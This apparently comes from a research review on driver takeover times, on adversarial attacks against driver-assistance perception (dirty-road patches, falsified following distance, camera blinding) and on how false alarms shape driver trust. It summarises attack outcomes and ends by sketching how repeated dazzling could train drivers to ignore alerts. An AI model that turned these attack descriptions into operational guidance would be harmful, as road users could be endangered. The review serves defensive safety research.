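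A simulator can bias results in either direction. Nobody can get hurt, so a driver may not intervene when they would have braked on a real road. Some of Payre's participants said that the hacking did not feel real or that they knew it was a simulation. But people in an experiment also expect something to happen. Aliebrahimi's drivers met an attack near the end of every drive, so by the third or fourth drive they had good reason to expect one. Randomizing the order of the attacks spreads this effect across them but does not remove it.

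Most drivers also experienced each attack only once. Ban and Jeon cite work by Louw and colleagues (2019), who exposed drivers to repeated silent failures of the automation that were not caused by attacks. At first the drivers stared at the instrument cluster, but with each failure they looked at it less and at the road more. First reactions may therefore be a poor guide to what a driver does after several alerts.

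The bright-light drive is the closest of these experiments to an attack on a car's camera, but Aliebrahimi describes no sensor-fault alert or takeover request in it. The results show what some drivers do when a blinded car gives no warning, but not how many of the seven who carried on would have stopped if the car had warned them.

Researchers have begun to test attacks outside the simulator. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* reports an on-road experiment in which 50 people drove a medium-heavy truck and faced an unexpected attack. It compares professionally trained drivers with ordinary ones and examines whether knowing about the threat or having basic instructions changes how drivers respond.

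## How much time does a driver need, and how much does an attack leave?

After a takeover request, drivers in experiments typically need two to four seconds to make their first deliberate steering or braking input. Some attacks leave less time than that. One attack on lane centring moved a simulated car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds, and another on adaptive cruise control left 1.5 to 2.2 seconds between a real car's collision warning and the impact. Drivers who are watching the road can react before a warning, so the time they have depends largely on when they notice that something is wrong.

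### From first touch to stable control

Measured takeover times depend on which driver action researchers treat as the end of the takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles, mainly about Level 3 handovers. Some researchers measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until the first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The first touch is partly a reflex, and its timing varies little between situations, while the time to the first conscious input varies much more because the driver has to work out what to do.

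In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator. Each request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash on a 100 km/h motorway. Drivers who had been more alert and had looked at the road more often pressed the button and looked up sooner. The time to the first conscious input depended more on whether drivers felt able to handle the situation. Slower drivers also checked their side mirrors more, so they may have taken longer because they were being careful.

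The most widely used average, 2.72 seconds, comes from a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover times, published by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues. The times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and each is the mean for a group of drivers, so individual times vary even more. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which uses the same data, a button press counted as taking over, so the average for a first effective input is probably somewhat longer. But 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds, perhaps because the drivers were trained testers who were watching the road.

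There is no agreed measure of when control becomes stable. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, but no accepted criterion. Recordings from ordinary roads give a partial answer. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected clips of Level 2 takeovers from 364 drivers. All the cars had OpenPilot, an open-source assistance system that owners can add to many production models. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and OpenPilot only recorded.

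In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou compared the lowest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) in the five seconds before and after that moment. It was lower afterward in 78.5% of cases. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The danger can therefore keep growing for a second or more after the driver has control, though this doesn't mean the handover caused the increase.

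### What makes drivers slower

Traffic slowed drivers' takeovers more than a phone conversation did in an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016). The table gives the younger drivers' average takeover times in seconds.

| Traffic | No other task | Phone conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Light** | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| **Medium** | 3.32 | 3.70 |
| **Heavy** | 3.52 | 3.66 |

Older drivers were about as quick, but a conversation leaves the eyes free, unlike reading. In a less urgent test by Li and colleagues (2018), young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds, and older ones took 4.33 seconds.

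The form of the alert also affects how quickly drivers respond. Yoon and colleagues (2019) found that drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a purely visual request and 2.11 seconds when it came with a sound. Adding a sound also made drivers watching a video 0.45 seconds faster. A car at 100 km/h travels 12.5 metres in that time. This is indirect evidence that Tesla's removal of the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert could slow drivers' responses.

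Drivers also respond faster when they have less time. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers took 2.10 seconds to respond when the request to take over came five seconds before the hazard, and 2.89 seconds when it came seven seconds before. Drivers in a hurry tend to overreact, so a faster response isn't necessarily better. Liang and colleagues examined studies that recommended a particular amount of notice, and calculated that it left an average of 6.0 seconds after the driver's first conscious input. This suggests that finishing a takeover safely takes considerably longer than starting one.

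Without a warning, the driver must first notice the failure. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) cites a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. At 100 km/h, a car covers 172 metres in that time. An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, measured mostly from a request to take over, is therefore a poor guide to failures without a warning. A Level 2 driver may respond faster than the Level 3 drivers in most of these takeover experiments, but only after seeing a reason to take over.

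### One hundred metres at 100 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, towards a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead. The driver gets an alert and starts braking 2.5 seconds later. By then the car has travelled 69 metres, so about 30 metres remain. The car needs about 55 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared, so it hits the obstacle at about 67 km/h.

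A detector that waits for several bad camera frames before alerting the driver leaves even less time to respond. The table shows the effect of this delay, with the driver's response time held at 2.5 seconds.

| Delay before the alert | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 31 m | 67 km/h |
| **0.5 seconds** | 17 m | 84 km/h |
| **1 second** | 3 m | 97 km/h |
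| **1.1 seconds or more** | none | 100 km/h |

With the obstacle 100 metres away, the driver would have to start braking within 1.6 seconds to stop in time. Few of the average takeover times above are that short. With seven seconds' notice, the obstacle would be 194 metres away, and the driver could wait five seconds before braking.

The example leaves out steering, which might avoid the obstacle in less distance if the next lane is free. It also assumes full braking at once, but drivers take a moment to press the pedal hard. If the obstacle is a slower-moving vehicle, the driver has more time.

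### Out of the lane in under a second

An attack on steering can leave less time than this because a car is never far from the edge of its lane. Sato and colleagues tested a dirt-like road patch that makes lane-centring software detect a bend where there is none. They applied it digitally to recorded drives in 80 scenarios and calculated how OpenPilot would steer. At least 97.5% of the attacks worked, and the car reached the lane line in an average of 0.9 seconds or less.

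"Dirty Road Can Attack" counted an attack as successful if it pushed the car to the lane line within 2.5 seconds, a sideways move of 0.735 metres on a motorway or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. A car that reaches the line has not yet crashed, so a driver on an empty road would have longer to recover. But in a separate simulation without a driver, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

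To test whether drivers would see the patch and take over before it had any effect, Sato and colleagues showed 100 people a sequence of still images of the approaching patch and asked at each one whether they would take over. They told participants the survey was about road surfaces and did not mention attacks. Even with the most visible version, fewer than 25% would have taken over before the car began to swerve. With the two fainter versions, fewer than 15% would have done so 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same share as for a clean repair patch.

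The survey excluded anyone who would have taken over on the normal road, so it left out the most cautious drivers. It also relied on what people said they would do after seeing still images, which give no sense of speed. Even so, the result fits the online survey by Zhang, Chen and Xiong, in which the dirty patch worried people less than an altered stop sign.

*WIP*, a workshop paper on the same attack by Sato, Shen and colleagues, considers whether a suspicious driver could react faster. It divides a 2.5-second reaction into 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and 0.75 seconds to move. The car starts to swerve about one second before it leaves the lane, so a driver who first notices the swerve has only 0.25 seconds to recognise the hazard before having to move. This argument is weaker for a driver already gripping the wheel, because the 2.5 seconds is a reaction time for braking and a driver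 who feels the wheel turn may resist it sooner. The experiments did not test this.

Sato and colleagues also drove a Toyota Camry fitted with OpenPilot at about 45 km/h past cardboard boxes standing just outside the lane. They fed the false lane position directly into the software, without putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs. Its lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane position. The forward-collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was less than six metres away.

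### A false distance to the car ahead

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, made small changes to the live camera image used by adaptive cruise control. The vehicle ahead seemed farther away than it was, so the car sped up. In a simulator, with the car approaching slower traffic at 60 mph, every attack ended in a collision when nothing could intervene.

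They then added a simulated driver and limits on how hard the system could accelerate or brake. With automatic emergency braking switched off, 82.6% of the attacks still ended in a collision. Switching it on did not change that figure when it used the altered camera image, but the collision rate fell to 48.7% when it had a separate, unaltered camera.

Emergency braking fails here because it relies on time to collision. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has three seconds left. If the software overestimates the gap by 15 metres, roughly the average error that Zhou and colleagues caused in their road tests, it calculates 4.5 seconds and does not brake yet. Even with the correct distance, emergency braking often acted too late because the attack changed the car's speed gradually.

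The same interventions prevented every collision from two cruder attacks, one of which succeeded in 534 of 1,000 runs without them. Those attacks altered the image more visibly, and the simulated driver reacted to the change. In a real car, this defence works only if the car displays the camera image and the driver is looking at it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on a Lexus fitted with OpenPilot, behind a moving dummy car made of plastic pipe. The Lexus followed the dummy safely without the attack but hit it during the attack, even though the Lexus's emergency braking was active. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision. If the Lexus was travelling at its set speed of 45 km/h and the dummy had been standing still, a driver who braked within one second could have stopped after the longest warning but not after the shortest.

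### When interventions conflict

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared the defences separately. They gave a simulated OpenPilot car a false distance to the vehicle ahead, a false lane curvature, or both. The car travelled at 50 mph through six traffic situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. Without intervention, every run ended in an accident, which meant hitting the vehicle ahead, leaving the lane or hitting a vehicle alongside. The table gives the share of accidents each defence prevented, with each figure based on about 120 runs.

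| What could intervene | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver** | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| **Emergency braking using the false data** | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| **Emergency braking with its own sensor** | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| **Driver and limits on commands** | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| **Driver, limits and emergency braking with its own sensor** | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Emergency braking with its own sensor worked perfectly against a false distance, where the right response is to brake in a straight line. It was much less useful when the car was leaving its lane. It still prevented some of those accidents, because in those cases the car was also approaching another vehicle and braked to a stop before it left the lane.

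In the last column, where both values were false, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, the limits and emergency braking together prevented only 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to their priority rules, under which emergency braking overrides the driver. If the car is drifting towards the next lane while closing on the vehicle ahead, the driver needs to steer, but the braking system takes over and blocks the correction.

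That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver and the limits prevented even fewer accidents (38%) without emergency braking than with it. The limits cap braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, half the value used in the worked example. These limits may have restricted the simulated driver as well as the assistance system, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. They found much smaller differences when only one value was false.

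The simulated driver's own actions can also conflict. During an emergency stop, it holds the steering angle fixed, so it does not correct its position in the lane while braking for the vehicle ahead. Real drivers can brake and steer at once, though not always well.

### How much protection does emergency braking give?

Emergency braking doesn't need the driver to notice anything, but it helps reliably only if it has its own source of data. Even then, the results of the two simulations differ. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, it prevented every accident caused by a false distance, but in those by Zhou and colleagues, nearly half the attacks still succeeded. The attack in the Zhou simulation was designed to change the car's speed gradually, and the car was travelling 10 mph faster.

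A separate sensor doesn't help if the system's threshold for braking is too high. In the Camry tests, emergency braking never activated, although only the lane data were false. Based on the car's manual, Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota set it to brake only when a collision is extremely likely, which avoids dangerous false alarms. The system is designed to recognise vehicles and people, so it may also be poor at detecting cardboard boxes beside the lane.

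Some cars lose their factory emergency braking when an owner installs OpenPilot, as both simulation papers point out. This matters less for ordinary buyers, whose cars keep the maker's own combination of systems.

### Is an attentive driver enough?

The simulated drivers in both studies normally act after exactly 2.5 seconds. Sato and colleagues use the same figure, which they took from a California handbook for commercial drivers that gives 2.5 to 2.75 seconds for ordinary driving. British guidance uses three seconds. The 2.5-second figure is close to the meta-analysis average of 2.72 seconds, so it is a fair estimate for a typical driver who receives a clear request.

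The simulations give every driver the same takeover time and assume that every driver responds. Aliebrahimi's simulator experiment showed that people don't always respond. Takeover times also have a long tail, so some drivers need far longer than the average. Both assumptions make drivers look more capable than they are.

In other respects they underestimate the driver. The simulated driver of Zhou and colleagues notices any listed anomaly within a hundredth of a second, but counts a following distance as unsafe only when it is shorter than, for example, one vehicle length. Unless a collision warning or another anomaly comes first, this driver doesn't react to a shrinking gap until it passes that threshold. Real drivers brake earlier. Wang and Zhou found that people tended to take over when the assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead more urgently than their model of human braking predicted.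 In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to do so before the automation switched off. However, these recordings include only drivers who took over, so they can't show how many would have missed the danger.

Chen and colleagues also varied the reaction time of a driver acting alone. Cutting it from 2.5 seconds to one second raised the share of accidents prevented from 48% to 78% against false curvature, but only from 40% to 53% against a false distance. Lengthening it from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds lowered the share to 40% against false curvature and left it almost unchanged, at 42%, against a false distance. Each figure comes from about 120 runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

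A quick reaction therefore helps, especially with steering, but even a driver who always reacted within one second failed to prevent nearly half of the accidents when the attack falsified the distance. Not all of these failures were due to the attack, since OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without one, ten of them when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop. The results are still good evidence that an attentive driver is not a sufficient last defence, because most real drivers take longer than one second to react, and no driver can react to a danger before it becomes visible.

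## What do repeated warnings do to trust and readiness to take over?

People who hear many false alarms become less willing to act on the next one, and they may stop assuming they are safe when no alarm sounds. But a few false alarms can have little effect on trust. In one simulator experiment, drivers who received four false requests to take over trusted the car almost as much as drivers who received none, whereas four missed hazards lowered trust sharply. The experiment did not report takeover times, so it doesn't show whether drivers who trust a car less take over more slowly.

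Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary errors in alarms, so it applies to attacks on sensors only indirectly.

### How often an alert is right

The chance that an alert is real depends on three rates. The hazard rate, *p*, is the share of the time in which the hazard is present. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of hazardous moments that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of safe moments that do so. The chance that an alert is real is then

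*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The numerator is the rate of true alerts, and the denominator is the rate of all alerts, true and false. With a hazard rate of 0.001, a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, about 9% of alerts are real, the same one in eleven as in the blocked-camera example at the start. If the false-alarm rate rises to 0.05, about 2% of alerts are real.

Even a detector that caught every hazard would raise the 9% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The other two rates affect it far more, as the table shows with the hit rate held at 0.99.

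| Hazard present | *F* = 0.1% | *F* = 1% | *F* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1% of the time** | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| **1% of the time** | 91% | 50% | 17% |
| **10% of the time** | 99% | 92% | 69% |

The hazard rate changes from one drive to the next. Suppose glare blinds a camera for 0.1% of the time over a year, but for 10% of the time on a winter commute into a low sun. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, camera alerts would be nearly always wrong over the year, but nine in ten would be right on that commute. A driver who has learned over the year to distrust the alerts will distrust them on the commute too. Calibrated trust would require this driver to trust the same message more on some roads than on others.

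When there is no warning, the camera is almost always clear, even if the detector is poor. With the original three rates, and counting in minutes, the camera is blocked in only about one of every 99,000 minutes without a warning. If the detector missed half of all blockages, that would rise to one in 2,000, or about one minute in 33 hours of driving. Few drivers would notice, so it can take them a very long time to learn that a system misses blockages, though they quickly learn that it gives false alarms.

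### Crying wolf

When people have heard so many false alarms that they respond slowly to an alert or ignore it, researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. It is a loss of compliance, which is different from a loss of reliance. It makes sense to comply if a system's alerts are usually right, and to rely on the system if its silence is usually right. False alarms mainly make alerts less believable, so they should lower compliance, while misses make silence less believable and should lower reliance.

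The distinction grew out of a non-driving experiment. For *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a task that resembled controlling a factory process, with a warning indicator to help them. The students partly adjusted to how often the warnings were right, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. Meyer saw signs of two separate kinds of trust in the results, and later developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

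Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no help, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. A third group had an alert that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alert never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

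The alert that gave false alarms did more damage than the one that missed failures. To measure how well the students told failures from normal readings, Dixon and colleagues used *d′*, a standard score that is higher when people make fewer errors of either kind.

| Alert | *d′* |
|---|---|
| **Always right** | 3.20 |
| **None** | 3.03 |
| **Many misses** | 2.61 |
| **Many false alarms** | 2.04 |

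The students with the false alarms would therefore have done better with no alert. But they still paid attention to it. When the alert was right, they reported a failure 93% of the time, compared with 96% in the group whose alert was always right. When it was false, they followed it 35% of the time. They seem to have treated the alert as a reason to check the gauge, which they sometimes misread.

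The joystick task provided evidence that false alarms affect reliance as well as compliance. Students who had frequent false alarms tracked the target significantly worse than those with the perfect alert, even in trials with no failure and no alert, apparently because they were still checking the gauge. If false alarms affected only compliance, these students should have ignored the gauge while the alert was silent and concentrated on the target. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, as the theory predicts.

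Each group had only about eight people, and each person in the false-alarm group had only eight quiet trials. But earlier experiments with simulated drone flights point the same way. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports one that tracked pilots' eyes. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks, although only misses should have had this effect.

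This result does not transfer directly to driving. The students had at least 18 seconds to respond to each failure, while a driver may have two. Lost reliance was also a disadvantage for the students, because every glance at the gauge took their eyes off the target, whereas a Level 2 driver is supposed to be checking on the car all the time. If false camera alerts make such a driver watch the road more closely between alerts, the lost reliance is a benefit, but not if they make the driver watch the dashboard.

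### Alarms that make sense to the driver

In the gauge experiment, an alert was either right or wrong. Drivers also judge whether an alarm makes sense, and this seems to matter a good deal. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, tested this in a simulator with 64 drivers aged 20 to 35.

Each driver met 17 traffic events on an urban road. Five would end in a collision if the driver did nothing, and the other 12 were harmless, such as a vehicle parking. One group drove without an alarm. A second group heard an alarm only for the five dangerous events, a third heard it for all 17 events, and a fourth heard it for the five dangerous events and at 12 random moments.

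The third and fourth groups each heard 17 alarms, of which five (29%) were useful, so the formula gives both systems the same poor score. But random alarms lowered drivers' trust and compliance, while alarms for harmless events encouraged both during later events. A driver who hears an alarm and sees a car pulling into a parking space can work out what the system responds to, even if the alarm was unnecessary.

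Lees and Lee exposed drivers to false alarms far more often than they occur on the road. They cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system switched on and received about 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. At that rate, a driver would have to cover about 2,700 miles to get 12 false alarms. Presenting them all in one session may exaggerate their effect, because the driver has no time to forget them. It could also understate the effect, because a volunteer who will be finished in an hour has little reason to get annoyed.

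Sensor-fault alerts are probably more like the alarms for parking cars when the driver can see the cause, and more like the random ones when the driver can't. Lees and Lee sort alarms by whether the designer intended them, whether the driver can predict them and whether they are useful. A camera message during a snowstorm is intended and predictable, even if the driver doesn't need it. If someone aims a narrow beam at the camera on a clear night, the message is just as correct, but the driver may not know what caused it. Lees and Lee call this kind of alarm "unappreciated" and expect it to reduce trust and compliance, but they did not test it. Their favorable results for unnecessary alarms may therefore not apply to alerts that an attacker causes.

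### Eight requests to take over

Unlike a collision alarm, which leaves the driver in charge of the car, a request to take over interrupts whatever the driver is doing. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) had students play Tetris on a tablet in a simulated Level 3 car until a voice said "Takeover" and the automation switched off. This happened eight times over two drives of about 15 minutes each, for ordinary hazards such as deer, a cyclist, roadworks and a bus that stopped suddenly.

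In one group, all eight requests were valid. In the second, the 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 6th were false. In the third, the car missed the hazard on those same four occasions and made no request. Every 25 seconds, the students rated their trust in the car from 0 to 10.

| Group | Participants | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| **All requests valid** | 16 | 7.97 |
| **Four false requests** | 22 | 7.70 |
| **Four missed hazards** | 21 | 5.60 |

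The first two groups did not differ significantly in trust, and both trusted the car significantly more than the group with the misses. So half of the requests could be false without measurably reducing trust. Ayoub and colleagues left the false-alarm group out of their later analysis because its trust had not fallen.

This result does not establish that drivers will tolerate false requests. The experimenters had told this group that false alarms could occur, so the students had an explanation for them. A false request was also only a brief interruption, in which they paused a game, held the wheel for a while and then resumed the game, whereas a missed pedestrian threatens a crash. And nobody could really ignore a request, because the automation had already switched off and the car would make an emergency stop if the driver did nothing. The design was good for measuring trust but poorly suited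 to detecting a cry-wolf effect. The experimenters published no takeover times.

The result also differs from that of Lees and Lee, who found that false alarms lowered trust. Their drivers heard 12 false alarms instead of four and were driving the car themselves. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

People's trust changes in different ways, which averages can obscure. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used the same design, apparently with the same students, and sorted 70 of them into three groups. The 31 "believers" trusted the car more as the experiment went on. The 23 "oscillators" began with the most trust, which then rose and fell depending on what had just happened. The 16 "disbelievers" began with low trust, which stayed low or fell further. The groups don't reflect personality alone, because the sorting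 also took account of which errors each student had experienced. Some students may have been disbelievers only because they were given the car that missed things.

### One false alarm, early or late

*A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the timing of a false alarm affects trust. Nineteen students each made 16 three-minute drives in a moving simulator, with four hazards in every drive. In some drives, an alarm sounded for all four hazards, and in others for none. The remaining drives had one false alarm, either early in the drive or between the third and fourth hazards. The students used buttons on the wheel to adjust their trust rating on a scale from one to five.

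| Drive | Average trust |
|---|---|
| **Alarm for every hazard** | 3.51 |
| **One late false alarm** | 3.44 |
| **One early false alarm** | 3.29 |
| **No alarm for any hazard** | 3.18 |

The difference between early and late false alarms was not significant. An early one looks worse, which would fit older research cited by Sheng and colleagues, in which early errors did more harm. Only the drives without alarms stood out, and even they did not differ significantly from those with an early false alarm.

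We can't conclude from these numbers that a miss is worse than a false alarm, because the drives without alarms contained four misses and the others only one false alarm each. The reactions to single events are more informative. Trust fell within ten seconds of a false alarm in 25% of cases and rose in 19%. In the rest, the student either left the setting alone or took longer to change it. So one false alarm often makes no immediate difference to how much people say they trust a car.

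Sheng and colleagues also report "reaction times" for four of the students, with averages from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. These measure how long a student took to press the trust button after a false alarm, not how long they took to take over driving.

### Which alerts have researchers repeated?

The experiments above cover some kinds of alert much better than others.

| Alert | Repeated how often | Effect on the driver |
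|---|---|---|
| **False request to take over** | Four times in eight requests (Ayoub and colleagues) | Trust almost unchanged |
| **False collision alarm** | 12 times in one drive (Lees and Lee) | Less trust and compliance |
| **Unnecessary collision alarm with a visible cause** | 12 times in one drive (Lees and Lee) | More trust and compliance than after false alarms |
| **True sensor-fault alert** | Not in these experiments | Unknown |

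The last row matters most for a blinded camera. The nearest evidence is work by Luo and colleagues, cited by Ayoub and colleagues, which found that trust fell further when the cause of a problem was inside the car, such as a sensor error, than when it was outside, such as a roadblock. A sensor-fault alert might therefore lower trust by correctly reporting a fault inside the car. That would be fine while the sensor is blinded, but it becomes a problem if the driver still distrusts the car's alerts a month later, when the camera is working again.

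### Does less trust mean a slower takeover?

Repeated warnings could make drivers slower or quicker to take over. Drivers who doubt the alerts may check the road before acting, which takes time, but those who doubt the car may already be watching the road when an alert sounds.

Some evidence suggests that drivers who trust the automation less watch the road more, which may make them readier to take over. Ayoub and colleagues cite work by Hergeth and colleagues in which people who trusted an automated car more looked at the road less often. In their own data, frequent glances at the road screen were a sign of low trust. Liang and colleagues found that drivers who look at the road more often react sooner to a takeover request, though the link is weaker for their first deliberate steering or braking. Misses may also make drivers more watchful, as repeated silent failures did in an experiment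 by Louw and colleagues.

Ayoub and colleagues hope that a car could one day estimate trust from the driver's heart rate, skin and eyes, and step in when trust is too high or too low. Their best model predicted whether a student's trust was at least five out of ten with 81.6% accuracy, but trust was that high in 78% of the ratings, so always predicting high trust would have been nearly as accurate. With equal numbers of high and low ratings, the model was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals therefore contain some information about trust, but not yet enough to use for adjusting a car's warnings.

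Time pressure can also affect whether people follow a car's advice. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had 54 people watch a simulated drive in which a voice stated how accurate the car's advice was and then gave advice, such as whether to avoid a possible collision. When people had time to think, they followed the advice significantly more often at a stated accuracy of 90% than at 60%. In another experiment, 54 people with too little time to think tended to choose the cautious option whatever the car advised.

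If that holds on the road, a driver's low opinion of an alert may matter less when the danger looks immediate. But the participants only pressed keys and never found out whether the advice had been right, so they were responding to a stated percentage, not to experience of false alarms.

### How trust recovers

A request to take over can lower trust even when it is valid, but trust can recover. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Hergeth and colleagues that trust dropped strongly after the first request and then rose between the first and the eighth. People seem to get used to requests when there is a good reason for them.

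People's stated trust may recover sooner than their behavior. In the 2021 experiment, 42 students watched videos of an automated car. The first ten showed either only successes, to make the students trust the car too much, or only failures, to make them trust it too little. In the next 20, the car succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, depending on the session. The students' stated trust soon matched the car's new performance, but their decisions about whether to take over still depended on the first ten videos. Those who had begun with the failures changed their minds less often after seeing what the car did.

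A questionnaire could therefore suggest that a driver's trust has recovered after a run of false alarms, even though the driver still behaves differently at the wheel. Alternatively, changing a habit may take more than 20 videos. Nobody in this experiment was driving, and the car in the videos never issued a takeover request.

Some researchers describe these changes with equations. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving*, use a simple one, in which trust one second from now, *T*(*k* + 1), depends on trust now, *T*(*k*), and on how demanding the road is, *d*(*k*):

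*T*(*k* + 1) = *aT*(*k*) + *bd*(*k*) + *c*

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* vary between drivers. When *a* is between zero and one, trust drifts back to a resting level after a disturbance, and the closer *a* is to one, the longer this takes. The model has similar equations for perceived risk and mental workload. It predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or workload is high enough. A driver under heavy workload may therefore keep using automation they don't trust.

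Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to data from 16 people in a simulated car that never failed or gave a false alarm, so their results are not evidence about warnings. But the same kind of equation can show why the spacing of alerts might matter. Suppose *a* is 0.99 and each false alert lowers trust by one point. Half the loss is gone after about 69 seconds. If a false alert comes every ten minutes, trust recovers before the next one and never falls more than about one point below its resting level. If one comes every minute, the losses accumulate until trust is 2.2 points below that level after each alert.

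Such a driver would forgive any number of false alerts if they came far enough apart. Real drivers probably wouldn't, and this kind of model can't represent a driver deciding that a warning light is broken and no longer looking at it.

### Drivers who switch the system off

On the road, drivers who tire of a system can stop using it, which most experiments don't allow. For *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, Klingegård and Larsson surveyed Swedish drivers online in March 2021. The respondents included 1,002 users of adaptive cruise control and 461 users of lane-keeping assistance.

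Many drivers had wanted to use the system at times when they couldn't. The reasons are consistent with the sensors these functions usually depend on.

| Reason | Adaptive cruise control | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| **Dirty sensors** | 45% | 13% |
| **Glare** | 6% | 45% |
| **Bad weather** | 31% | 48% |
| **Complex traffic** | 43% | 27% |

It is quite normal for dirt or glare to stop a driver-assistance function. A driver whose lane keeping stops because of an attacker's light has probably had it stop in sunshine before.

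The survey also asked whether drivers turned a system off because it made driving less pleasant. Only about 6% of those with adaptive cruise control and 9% of those with lane keeping did so often or always, while about a quarter never did. Drivers who reported no limitations were more likely to say "never". Among adaptive cruise control users, 38% of those who reported no limitations gave this answer, compared with 22% of those who reported at least one. This fits the idea that unreliable sensors discourage people from using a system, but drivers who dislike a system may also remember more of its faults.

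Of the 636 drivers whose cars had lane keeping, 175 (28%) did not use it at all, compared with 10% for adaptive cruise control. Klingegård and Larsson did not ask these 175 drivers about limitations, so the figures above exclude them, and we don't know whether they avoided lane keeping because of alerts, poor steering or lack of interest. The respondents had answered a Facebook advertisement about driver-support systems. About 85% were men and most described themselves as early adopters of technology, so ordinary drivers may well be less patient.

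The survey didn't ask whether drivers ignored alerts, silenced them or got used to them. A driver who has learned to keep driving without reading a camera message would therefore appear in these figures as a satisfied user. Tesla's softened alert is also hard to judge, because drivers who keep the system on may be ignoring the message.

Unexplained braking is like a random alarm but harsher, because the driver feels it physically and the car behind may have to brake too. Klingegård and Larsson cite research in which drivers, as they gained experience, discovered unwanted actions such as a harsh response to another car cutting in. Drivers can see a car that cuts in, but they can't see any reason for phantom braking, so by Lees and Lee's reasoning it should damage trust more. However, Lees and Lee's experiment used only sounds, and the researchers who made a Tesla brake for projected images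 were testing the car, not the driver.

### Could an attacker teach drivers to ignore alerts?

Suppose someone dazzles a car's camera every evening on the same stretch of road. The car correctly reports the problem each time, but the road is clear and nothing happens. After two weeks, the driver stops reacting to the message. Then one evening the message appears when a stopped lorry is ahead. This attack works only if four things are true.

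The attacker must be able to set off alerts repeatedly in the same car. Blinding a camera can plausibly do this, but many other attacks can't, because the car doesn't detect them. When researchers jammed the parking sensors of four popular cars, none gave an alarm. The car's rules for restarting the system may also limit the number of alerts. If a system stays off until conditions have improved and the driver has gone some distance, as Subaru's does, a flickering light may produce one long interruption instead of 20 short ones.

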